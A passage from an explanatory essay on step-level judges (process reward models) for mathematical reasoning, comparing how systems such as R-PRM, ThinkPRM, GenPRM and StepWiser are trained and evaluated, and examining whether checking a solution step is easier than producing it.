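Choosing among whole solutions requires one score per trace. The product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used, treats them as independent probabilities and gives the chance that every step is correct. The minimum takes the score of the weakest step. A first-rejection rule reports the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which is what *ProcessBench* asks for. The rules can rank the same traces differently:

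| Step scores | Product | Minimum | First rejection at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 | step 3 |
| 0.95 for each of 20 steps | 0.36 | 0.95 | none |

The product ranks the short trace with a doubtful step slightly above a long trace with no doubtful steps. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so this length penalty mostly affects them. The minimum avoids the penalty, but a single false alarm is enough to give a good trace a low score, and false alarms are more likely in a long trace.

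Khalifa and colleagues scored a whole solution by adding the question "Is the solution correct?" after ThinkPRM's analysis and using the probability of "yes" as the score. When Xiong and colleagues chose among solutions that had all reached the right answer, they averaged the step scores. An average can hide an error, since nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.905. Xiong and colleagues also applied the judge while the generator was writing. The generator discarded each rejected step and tried again, up to five times, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 competition problems rose from 73.3% to 79.0%.

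### Judges that learn from human labels

R-PRM's labels come from PRM800K, where people judged which steps were right. They did not explain their decisions in a form that a judge could imitate, so She and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write four analyses for each case. They kept the roughly 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to predict each analysis and verdict word by word. They then trained the model on 269,000 pairs of analyses, each with one that ended in the labelled verdict and one that did not. This stage used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better analysis relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference point.

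The baseline is a score-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B judge that was also trained on PRM800K. It averages 56.5 over the four problem sets in *ProcessBench* (the paper reports 58.5, which does not match the average of its four scores). R-PRM reached 65.2 after the imitation stage and 70.4 after the preference stage, with ten analyses per step.

These averages are balanced F1 scores, and the underlying rates are less impressive on hard problems. The table shows the acceptance rate (*A*) and detection rate (*D*), in percent, for competition problems from MATH and olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

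| Judge | MATH *A* | MATH *D* | Balanced accuracy | Omni-MATH *A* | Omni-MATH *D* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 90.1 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 86.1 | 29.8 | 58.0 |
| R-PRM, imitation | 88.2 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 40.1 | 57.8 |
| R-PRM, preference | 83.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 60.6 |

On MATH, detection rose much more than acceptance fell. On Omni-MATH, balanced F1 rose from 44.3 to 60.1, but balanced accuracy gained less than three points, so extra false alarms offset most of the extra detections. The judge still did better than if it had become indiscriminately stricter, which would have lowered balanced accuracy because a detection counts only if the judge names the right step.

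The choice of threshold also accounts for part of the gain. At 0.5, the score-only judge accepts too many steps. It scores 58.3 on *PRMBench* at that threshold, but would score 66.5 at its best one. R-PRM's two versions scored 64.9 and 66.8 at 0.5. Picking the threshold on the test data overstates the baseline's performance, but on this benchmark the written analysis seems to have improved the placement of the threshold more than the ability to tell right steps from wrong ones.

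ThinkPRM needs far fewer labels. Khalifa and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K. They kept an analysis only if it had the right format, stayed under about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), and agreed with the human label on every step. They collected 1,000 analyses, covering about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned four reasoning models to imitate them. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

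Training on 65,000 analyses filtered to match the step labels produced a better judge than training on 128,000 filtered only for the right verdict on the final answer.

Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench* from 67.8 to 85.7. These scores appear to measure verdicts on whole solutions, so they are not comparable with those of the other judges here. Some of the improvement came from a drop in the share of outputs without a usable verdict, from 18.6% to 2.3%. A similar drop probably explains most of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement, since more than half of its outputs had been unusable. However, QwQ-32B-Preview improved from 50.6 to 73.1 on OlympiadBench after training on its own filtered analyses, even though it produced more unusable outputs than before, so formatting cannot explain its improvement.

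ThinkPRM was compared with a score-only judge built from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. When the two judges chose among candidate answers, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on the harder problems, unlike R-PRM's gain in balanced accuracy. The ThinkPRM and R-PRM results come from different tasks and different base models, and ThinkPRM's base model had already learned to reason at length.

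### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers instead label a step by testing whether a model can reach the right answer from it. In the double-counting trace, the first two steps are correct. A model might continue from them eight times and reach the right answer, 24, in five of these continuations, or *rollouts*, for a success rate of 5/8. If the model then continues eight times from step 3, which gives a total of 28, perhaps none of the rollouts reaches 24. The simplest rule, which Xiong and colleagues call absolute, labels a step correct if at least one rollout after it succeeds and wrong if all of them fail.

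A wrong step passes this test if the model can recover from it. If the model subtracts 4 for the overlap in even one rollout, it arrives at 24, and step 3 gets the label "correct". Zhao and colleagues found that many wrong steps had success rates above zero.

Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct prefix with probability *p*, then all *M* rollouts fail, and the rule labels the correct step wrong, with probability

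(1 − *p*)^*M*.

For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. More rollouts help, but only if the model can solve the problem at all:

| Success rate from the correct prefix | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.19 | under 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
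| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row could describe the same correct step with a different model continuing the trace. The label therefore depends on that model's solving ability as well as on the step. The method also needs a known final answer to compare the rollouts with, so it does not apply directly to proofs.

Both rollout-based designs try to reduce false labels. Zhao and colleagues vary the number of rollouts, using 128 when the initial success rate is below 10%, 32 when it is 90% or more, and 64 in between. Xiong and colleagues always use 16 rollouts, but they first have the generator try each problem 16 times and drop those it always or never solves. A problem that the generator solves 2% of the time has a 72% chance of being dropped. This filtering keeps many false labels out of the training data, but it also leaves hardly any problems that the generator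 cannot solve for the judge to learn from.

### GenPRM and StepWiser

GenPRM's training data comes from 7,500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the rollouts. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to check it, read the program's output, and identified the first wrong step. Zhao and colleagues discarded a solution if any of QwQ-32B's verdicts disagreed with the rollout labels, which removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. Models of three sizes then learned to reproduce the analyses, programs and verdicts.

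The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.0 on *ProcessBench* when trained on the same data without analyses, and 75.2 from a single sample when trained with analyses and programs. Most of the improvement came from the written analyses. When each judge wrote eight samples, the one trained only on written analyses scored 78.8, the one trained only on programs scored 69.6, and the one trained on both scored 80.5.

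The 15-point gain has two possible sources. Unlike the score-only judge, the generative judge can reason before giving its verdict and was trained on thousands of explanations written by a larger model.

StepWiser comes closer to separating them, because no stronger model writes its analyses. Xiong and colleagues used rollouts to label the steps of solutions to some 40,000 problems, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes four analyses of each step, and each analysis receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training makes analyses that score above the group's average more likely. If all four receive the same reward, that step contributes nothing to training.

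The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 35.7 when it learned by imitation to output only a verdict, 47.9 when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning, and 60.5 when it also wrote an analysis. Writing the analysis therefore added 12.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which rose from 34.3 to 36.2. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning ability that the larger model brings to its analyses. The larger generator solves 73.3% of a set of 500 competition problems and the smaller one 44.7%, so the larger model is better at solving problems and also gains more from analysis, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell which aspect of ability matters.

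The reward also has to be hard to earn by giving the same verdict every time. More than half of the labels were "correct", so Xiong and colleagues removed examples until correct and incorrect steps were equally common. Without this balancing, the larger judge learned to accept nearly every step and scored 47.9 instead of 60.5.

| Judge, about 7 billion parameters (2025) | Source of step labels | Training | Verdict only | With analysis |
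|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-PRM | people | imitation, then preference pairs | 56.5 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM | rollouts, filtered by QwQ-32B | imitation | 60.0 | 75.2 |
| StepWiser | rollouts | reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 60.5 |

The gain within each row is more informative than the differences between rows, because the designs start from different base models and R-PRM averages ten analyses. None of these judges matched o1-mini, which had scored 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt. GenPRM's best score was 82.6, from a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight analyses.

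Researchers can also train a judge without step labels, by rewarding it only for its verdict on the final answer. Xiong and colleagues compare their judge with one such design, RL-TANGO, which scored 43.9. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that criticises each of its own steps while solving a problem. They first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5, then rewarded it for correct answers and for judging its own final answer correctly. Its detection rate for its own wrong answers rose from 11.4% to 42.6%, averaged over five benchmarks, so it still accepted more than half of them. Its acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 98.8% to 89.8%. Its step verdicts have a balanced F1 of 67.4, but the labels for that test came from GPT-5-mini.

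### What relative labels repair

The absolute rule treats all success rates above zero alike. It gives the same label to a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% and to one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. StepWiser's alternative is to compare the rate after the step with the rate before it:

label = correct if (success rate after the step) ÷ (success rate before it) > γ

For the larger judge, γ is 0.7. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the ratio is 0.2, so the step counts as wrong even though the model sometimes recovers from it. A fall from 60% to 55% gives 0.92, and the step counts as correct. GenPRM uses the same ratio with a threshold of 0.8. Raising that threshold to 1.0 reduced the *ProcessBench* score from 75.2 to 72.3, below the absolute rule's 73.2. A sound step that leaves the success rate unchanged has a true ratio of 1, but sampling noise will often push the estimate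 below that.

Relative labels don't fix the mislabeling of correct steps on hard problems. If every rollout after a step fails but some before it succeeded, the ratio is 0 and the step counts as wrong, as it does under the absolute rule. If every rollout before it failed too, the ratio is 0 ÷ 0 and the step gets no label. For example, if a correct step leaves the success rate unchanged at 2%, with 16 rollouts before it and 16 after, both sets fail completely 52% of the time and the step gets no label. Another 20% of the time, at least one rollout before the step succeeds and none after it does, so the step counts as wrong. It can be labeled correct only in the remaining 28% of cases.

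Xiong and colleagues also tried a rule that takes the success rate and adds a weighted change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. This rule produced their best judge, which scored 61.9. When both success rates are zero, the rule's value is also zero, which is not above the threshold for a correct step.

Relative labels can correct the other labeling error, which occurs when the model recovers from a wrong step. The results fit this reasonably well. The larger StepWiser judge scored 53.8 with absolute labels and 60.5 with the ratio. GenPRM improved most over absolute labels on the easy problems of GSM8K, from 72.9 to 78.7, while its score on OlympiadBench fell from 73.2 to 72.2. However, the smaller StepWiser judge gained nothing from the ratio (36.1 against 36.2).

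The change also alters what the label means. A valid deduction that leads to a dead end lowers the success rate, so it may count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues intend this, since they want a positive step to be both correct and beneficial. But a judge trained on relative labels learns a somewhat different task from a local check, which tests only whether the step follows.

### The labelling model and the judge

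A judge's training can depend on a solver that is a different model. In GenPRM, the same Qwen models produced the labels and analyses used to train judges with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. With one analysis per step, these judges scored 57.3, 75.2 and 77.6 respectively. Because they shared the same training data, the difference must come from the judges' own abilities. StepWiser's main experiments cannot separate the judge's abilities from the solver's in this way, because the generator, the rollout model and the judge all start from the same base model.

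Human labels don't depend on a model's ability to solve the problem, but a model still writes the analyses used to train the judge. ThinkPRM and the imitation stage of R-PRM used only analyses that agreed with the human labels, so their training data probably includes few of the steps that the writing model regularly misjudged. The judge can still outperform that model. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*, and R-PRM scored 65.2 after imitating Llama's filtered analyses. The filtering had removed analyses with wrong verdicts, and R-PRM also benefited from averaging ten analyses.

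If rollouts mislabel many correct steps on hard problems, judges trained on those labels should raise too many false alarms on such problems. Some of the rates that She and colleagues collected fit this prediction. Math-Shepherd-7B, a score-only judge trained on rollout labels, accepts 91.7% of the error-free solutions from GSM8K but 73.0% of those from Omni-MATH. The score-only Qwen judge trained on human labels falls less, from 95.3% to 86.1%. But Llemma-PRM800K-7B, which was trained on human labels for the easier PRM800K problems, falls from 71.0% to 31.5%. Rollout labels can't have caused that drop, and longer solutions or unfamiliar problems may explain part of the drop for the other judges too.

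## The argument that a judge need not solve the problem

Even when a solver supplied the labels for a judge's training, the judge at work has something that no solver has, which is the finished trace. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

1. A trace divides into steps.
2. A trace is correct if every step follows from the problem statement and the earlier steps, and the last step answers the question.
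3. A judge can check each step locally.
4. Checking a step locally takes less ability than finding it.

If all four hold, a judge can confirm a solution it could never have produced, because it can perform each of the checks required. It can reject a faulty solution by finding one step that fails.

### Certificates and the asymmetry of verification

The idea comes from computer science, where a *certificate* is a piece of information that makes a claim easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 are factors takes one multiplication. A certificate can also show that no better solution exists. Suppose someone claims that the largest possible value of *x* + *y* is 3 when *x* + 2*y* ≤ 4 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 5. The point *x* = 2, *y* = 1 meets both conditions and reaches 3. Adding the two conditions gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, so *x* + *y* cannot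 exceed 3. Instructions for combining the conditions like this are called a dual certificate, and they are easy to follow even when they were hard to find.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gave this idea its current form in AI. Wei writes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku or the code behind a site like Instagram. But he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also says that a proposed final answer to a competition math problem is trivial to check if you have the answer key, which doesn't show that the task is easy for a judge without one.

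*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the asymmetry to language-model judges. It cites Wei, factorisation and dual certificates as reasons to study judging as an ability in its own right, not a by-product of solving. The judges in the paper assess whole solutions, though, so the argument about judging individual steps needs separate support.

Unlike a certificate, a trace in ordinary prose has no fixed procedure for checking it. Multiplying 83 by 97 settles whether the factorisation is right, but a judge that finds nothing wrong with a trace may have missed an error. The closest equivalent to a certificate is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give two reasons why such proofs are easy to check: each statement has exactly one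 meaning, and each part states what it assumes and what it concludes. Prose is often ambiguous and often leaves assumptions and conclusions unstated.

### Dividing a trace into steps

The first premise is trivially true, because any text can be cut into pieces, but the pieces also have to be worth checking. The judge in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) joins any step shorter than 12 tokens to the next one. Step boundaries need not limit what a judge reads. This one reads the whole solution, including the later steps, although its instructions call for only a local check of the current step.

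Steps are harder to judge when they rely on something from much earlier, such as a definition or a lemma on the first page. Barkallah and colleagues therefore rewrite the proof before judging it. A language model turns the proof into modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument connecting them, and records which modules use which conclusions. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any conclusions taken from other modules are correct. In a final call, the model turns the objections into verdicts on the original steps.

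One example is a proof for a problem from the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten version shows them to the judge together, so the judge can find the error with a local check.

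Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 mini, running it eight times and rejecting a step if any run objected to it. The model found about 90% of the wrong steps with or without the rewriting, but it wrongly rejected 28% fewer steps per solution with the rewriting. Some of the benefit remained when the model read the rewritten proof all at once instead of module by module. Judging the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution in view, did worse than the full method. So the gain seems to come at least partly from writing out what each step assumes, not just from dividing the proof.

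This supports the first premise, provided that someone has stated the premises of each step so that a judge can check it. The rewriting can also cause errors, because a model that misunderstands a proof may misstate it or repair it without saying so. Barkallah and colleagues can reduce this risk by having a model compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.

### Errors that belong to no single step

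The second premise is logically sound. If the first step follows from the problem, the second from the problem and the first step, and so on to the end, then the answer follows from the problem. But the wrong statement may be one that the trace leaves out.

A missing case is the usual example. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The solution splits a number α into an integer *m* and a remainder β, but omits the case where *m* is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. The open-weight judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. A judge that checks only whether the written cases are right may find no error.

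But at some point the solution concludes, explicitly or implicitly, that the claim holds for every α, and this doesn't follow from the cases it covers. The double count of multiples of 6 and 8 also fails at an inference, the one marked by "so". Missing cases are therefore compatible with the second premise, as long as the judge treats the overall conclusion as a step that needs its own check. That check may be large, because the judge has to work out what the cases are before deciding whether they are complete. This is easy for odd and even numbers but can otherwise require a good understanding of the problem.

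*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses automated theorem provers on logic problems. After checking each step individually, it collects the valid ones that add something new and separately tests whether they are enough to settle the conclusion. A theorem prover can run this last test by fixed rules, while a language model has to do it by reading.

A trace can also answer the wrong question. Suppose a trace for the counting problem counts the numbers divisible by 6 *and* 8 instead. These are the multiples of 24, and four of them are below 100, so the mathematics behind its answer of 4 is correct even though the question was misread. For research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues therefore first ask a model whether the statement being proved matches the assigned problem. This check takes careful reading but little ability to solve the problem, so misread questions weaken the argument less than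 missing cases do.

The usual formal definition of a step judge does not require it to check whether a trace completes the proof. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that their definition concerns only whether each step is a legitimate inference. Under that definition, an ideal judge could accept a trace that stops halfway.

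### Gaps in the reasoning and borrowed theorems

The third premise is that each step can be checked locally, but people and models leave things out when they write. *LogicTrack* (2026) gives "a father is a parent" as an example of knowledge that a step may rely on without stating it. Any judge can supply that. At the other extreme, a trace for the counting problem might consist of the single line "The answer is 24," and checking that step means solving the whole problem. Most steps fall in between, and the more the writer leaves out, the more of the solution the judge has to find.

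One way to protect the premise is to make the writer responsible for gaps. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) warns the generator that a judge will assume the generator cannot explain any step it leaves unexplained. It also instructs the judge to reject a proof that omits lengthy algebra or calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious. The judge then only has to notice a gap, not fill it. But what counts as obvious depends on the reader, so a weaker judge may reject sound steps because it can't see why they are true.

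*Hard2Verify* follows a different rule. When a solution says that one case follows "by a similar argument" to another, the guidelines require annotators to verify that the argument carries over. A judge must do the same to agree with them reliably. A judge that correctly notices the solution left something out could still do badly on such a step.

The guidelines also require annotators to check that all of a theorem's assumptions hold and that the solution states and applies its conclusion correctly. A judge that doesn't know the theorem can't do this from the trace alone. For instance, the solution with the missing case invokes Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out between whole numbers. The annotators needed some familiarity with the theorem to object that the solution should have specified the estimate it was using and the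 choice of *n*.

Still, knowing a theorem is different from thinking to use it. A solver has to pick the theorem out of everything that might help, whereas a judge sees it named in the trace and can look it up. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on research-level proofs, letting it search the web for definitions and telling it to check every cited result. With the rewriting, a single run found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% without it, and about three quarters of its objections were right either way. Both versions could search the web, so the comparison does not show how much the search helped. The test also contains only 24 errors, so the difference is about three errors.

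### Whether checking a step is easier than finding it

A mathematical argument supports the fourth premise for some problems. Balcan and colleagues consider logical formulas with many conditions on true-or-false variables, where exactly one assignment satisfies every condition. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by going through the conditions. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory (RP ≠ NP), no efficient method, even one that uses random choices, can find the assignment for every such formula.

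Judging is generally no easier than solving when there is one correct trace and few possible steps to choose from. For example, a problem might have 100 variables to be set one at a time, and a judge that accepts a step only if it lies on the way to the solution. A solver with no ability could ask this judge whether the first variable is true. If the judge says no, the variable must be false, and the solver moves on to the next. After 100 questions it has the solution, so an efficient judge of this kind is also an efficient solver. This doesn't work if a single step sets all the variables at once, because there are then 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, too many to ask about each. There are also far too many possible sentences to try them all, although a good generator can narrow the choice to a few plausible ones.

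The fourth premise is plausible if the judge has to check whether a step is *valid*, but much less plausible if it has to check whether the step is *useful*. "There are 14 multiples of 7 below 100" is a valid step in a solution to the counting problem, but one has to know something about the solution to see that it doesn't help. Relative labels can penalise valid steps that don't help, so judges trained on them have to learn part of this harder task.

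Wei's example of the 900-digit numbers weakens this argument less than it seems to, because a solver has to decide what to calculate as well as calculate it, and the trace already shows the judge what to calculate. In the counting problem, checking that 6 × 16 = 96 is about as much work as doing the count, but a judge can confirm that the overlap contains four numbers without having thought of subtracting it.

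A more serious objection is that a judge has to find the refutation of a wrong step itself, whereas a correct step can come with reasons that the judge only has to follow. To reject the double count, the judge had to find a number that is on both lists, such as 48, and nothing in the trace pointed to it. This is a search, like solving, though often a smaller one. Multiplying out a factorisation shows whether it is true or false, but for a step in prose, rejecting a wrong one may take more ability than accepting a correct one. GPT-4.1 accepts 98.2% of the correct steps in *Hard2Verify* but rejects only 14.1% of the wrong ones, though leniency could also explain the gap.

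Defenders of the argument can answer that a judge doesn't have to refute a step to reject it. The double-counting trace gives no reason to think the two lists have nothing in common, and a judge could reject step 3 for that alone. This is a fair answer, but it again depends on how much explanation the judge should demand, since a judge that demands too much will reject good traces.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested several model families on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and reports that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right. Explicit criteria improved their accuracy, which suggests that they were not using their full ability. These results count against any general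 claim that judging is easier than solving for language models. They are weaker evidence against the premise, which concerns the ability that a check requires, not how well current models use the ability they have.

### How small error rates add up

Even if all four premises are true, a judge that makes occasional mistakes on single steps can be unreliable on whole traces. Suppose it wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of correct steps, independently of one another. It then accepts a correct trace of *n* steps with probability

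(1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 0.02 and 20 steps, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the judge rejects a third of the correct traces. The share of correct traces that it rejects rises quickly with length:

| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

The calculation is right, but assuming independence is too pessimistic for at least some judges. GPT-5 accepts 94.35% of the correct steps in *Hard2Verify*, where solutions average 9.3 steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept only about 58% of error-free solutions of that length, but it accepts 85.7% of the error-free solutions. Independent mistakes could produce that figure only if these solutions averaged fewer than three steps. More likely, the false alarms cluster, many of them in solutions that do contain an error.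 For example, a judge that objects one step too early rejects a correct step in a solution that it was right to reject.

The accumulation of step judgments helps a judge catch faulty solutions. GPT-5 detects 78.7% of wrong steps but rejects 93.7% of faulty solutions, because these contain about five wrong steps on average and rejecting one step is enough to reject the solution. This advantage is smaller when a solution has only one wrong step.

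Checking each step several times and taking a majority vote can remove the judge's mistakes if they are random, but not if the judge makes the same ones every time. Pandit and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting and found that votes over 4 to 16 samples were hardly better than a single verdict. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. These results suggest that this model's mistakes were mostly not random, but the scores combine false alarms with missed errors, so they don't show how voting affects false alarms alone.

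### Writing steps and judging them on *Hard2Verify*

Pandit and colleagues also directly compared solving with judging by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. For each solution, they recorded the share of steps that annotators marked correct and the share that the model judged correctly. The second share was higher for all but a few problems. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than generating, and that judges may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

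The comparison has a very low bar, however. Let *s* be the share of steps in a solution that are correct. A judge that accepts everything is right about exactly those steps, so it scores *s* without checking anything. A judge with acceptance rate *A* and detection rate *D* scores

*sA* + (1 − *s*)*D*,

which is greater than *s* whenever

(1 − *s*)*D* > *s*(1 − *A*).

In other words, the judge has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. With *s* = 0.6, *A* = 0.95 and *D* = 0.3, it scores 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69, which beats the writer's 0.6 even though the judge misses 70% of the errors. At the same acceptance rate, any detection rate above 7.5% would be enough.

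The published rates show the same thing for the benchmark as a whole, where 1,080 of the 1,860 steps are correct:

| Judge | Steps judged correctly | Wrong steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 judges a larger share of steps correctly than the generators wrote correctly, but it is still too unreliable to use for finding errors. On solutions where fewer than half of the steps are correct, even coin flips would usually score higher than the generator by this measure.

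The finding shows that the three models' verdicts on their own work contain some information. On most problems each model caught more of its own errors than it raised false alarms, so it could sometimes recognise a wrong step after writing it. But a model that makes a mistake in one attempt may well solve the problem in another. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model can judge solutions to problems it can't solve, and it gives little support to the claim that judges can be weaker than generators.

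### What a perfect step judge could do

*Verify to Amplify* proves how useful a good step judge would be. Suppose a generator writes a correct next step half the time. Its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a perfect judge checks each step as it appears, and the generator gets up to ten attempts per step, the chance that all ten attempts at a step fail is about one in a thousand, and the chance of completing all 20 steps is about 98%. The same approach can combine several generators, as long as at each step at least one of them has a reasonable chance of being correct.

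Real judges have to learn, and they make mistakes while learning. *Verify to Amplify* calls accepting a wrong step a *soundness* mistake and rejecting a correct one a *completeness* mistake. In the basic setting, the learner has a list of candidate judges, one of which is perfect, and an expert reveals the first error in each trace after the learner gives its verdict. If the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates it makes at most 10 mistakes.

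A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate judge would reject it. In the worst case, each false alarm eliminates just one candidate, so the learner can raise 1,023 false alarms. For the class of judges that produces this worst case, allowing the learner to accept a single wrong step reduces the total number of mistakes to one.

The more often the judge accepted wrong steps in training, the weaker the guarantee against wrong traces from the combined generator and judge. False alarms, in which the judge rejects a correct step, mostly make the system answer "I don't know". The guarantee also depends on training the judge on traces produced under its own verdicts. If the judge is trained only on traces from a generator working with a perfect judge, its training data doesn't include what the generator does after a false alarm, and it may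 accept errors that appear only then.

These results assume much of what the four premises are meant to establish. They take for granted that steps can be checked locally and that one of the candidate judges is perfect. The training labels come from an expert or from a complete set of correct solutions to each problem. The theorems don't relate a judge's accuracy to its ability to solve problems, so they don't show that a poor solver could become an accurate judge.

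The result about completing traces also needs a judge that does more than a local check. The generator must be able to reach a full solution from every sequence of steps that the judge accepts, and *Verify to Amplify* notes that this requirement suits settings where the judge checks for progress as well as validity. A judge that checks only validity would let the generator keep listing multiples of 7. A judge that recognised progress perfectly could solve the problem by proposing steps and discarding the bad ones, unless it almost never proposed a right one.

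## Whether better solvers make better judges

If the argument about local checks is right, a model could be good at judging solutions to problems that it solves badly. One way to check this is to have many models both solve problems and judge solutions, and see whether the better solvers are also better judges.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer questions with known answers several times each. When it got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs. A judge had to pick the better answer in each pair. It saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got no credit for a pair if its two choices conflicted. Four of the judge models also answered the questions themselves. The table shows the percentage each one got right in each role.

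| Model (2024) | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The paper gives Llama's solving score as 63.3 for mathematics and 67.9 for reasoning. Only the reverse is possible with 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions.)

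Overall, the four models rank in the same order on both tasks, and for three of them the two scores differ by no more than about two points. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge these pairs correlates highly with its ability to solve the questions.

Coding is the exception. The models solved the coding problems more often than they picked the right program, by 14 to 38 points. There are only 42 coding pairs, but all four models show this gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that code is harder to evaluate. The instruction for the judge to write its own answer before looking at the pair may also matter. In mathematics, the judge can then pick the answer that matches its own. This helps much less with code, because correct programs can look quite different, so the judge's own program does not reveal which one in the pair fails. Stronger judges overcame the difficulty. For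 example, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest reasoning setting.

### Why the two scores are not comparable

Equal scores for solving and judging don't mean equal ability, because guessing can score higher on judging than on solving. A guess at an open mathematics question is almost never right. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time if it picks one at random and keeps that choice when the order changes. If it picks at random again for the second order, it is right in both orders only a quarter of the time, and if it always picks the first answer shown, it scores zero. Gemini's 26.2% on coding is about what independent random picks would give.

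Suppose a judge solves a share *s* of the questions and always picks the answer that matches its own. On the other questions its own answer is wrong, and a fraction *m* of the time it coincides with the wrong answer in the pair, so the judge picks that one. Otherwise it guesses and sticks to its guess. Its score is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) ÷ 2.

GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions. If it judged each pair by solving the question again and picking the answer that matched its own, guessing when neither did, it would score 77% if it never repeated the wrong answer in the pair and 54.6% if it always did. It actually scored 56.6%, near the bottom of that range. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, so it may often have made the same mistake again, and inconsistent choices would have lowered its score further. The close match between its solving and judging scores could therefore come largely from re-solving,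 which the prompt encouraged.

GPT-4o had also answered each question correctly at least once. That makes the pairs harder to tell apart, but it leaves out the problems GPT-4o never solves, which matter most for the argument.

### Fifteen models on easy and hard problems

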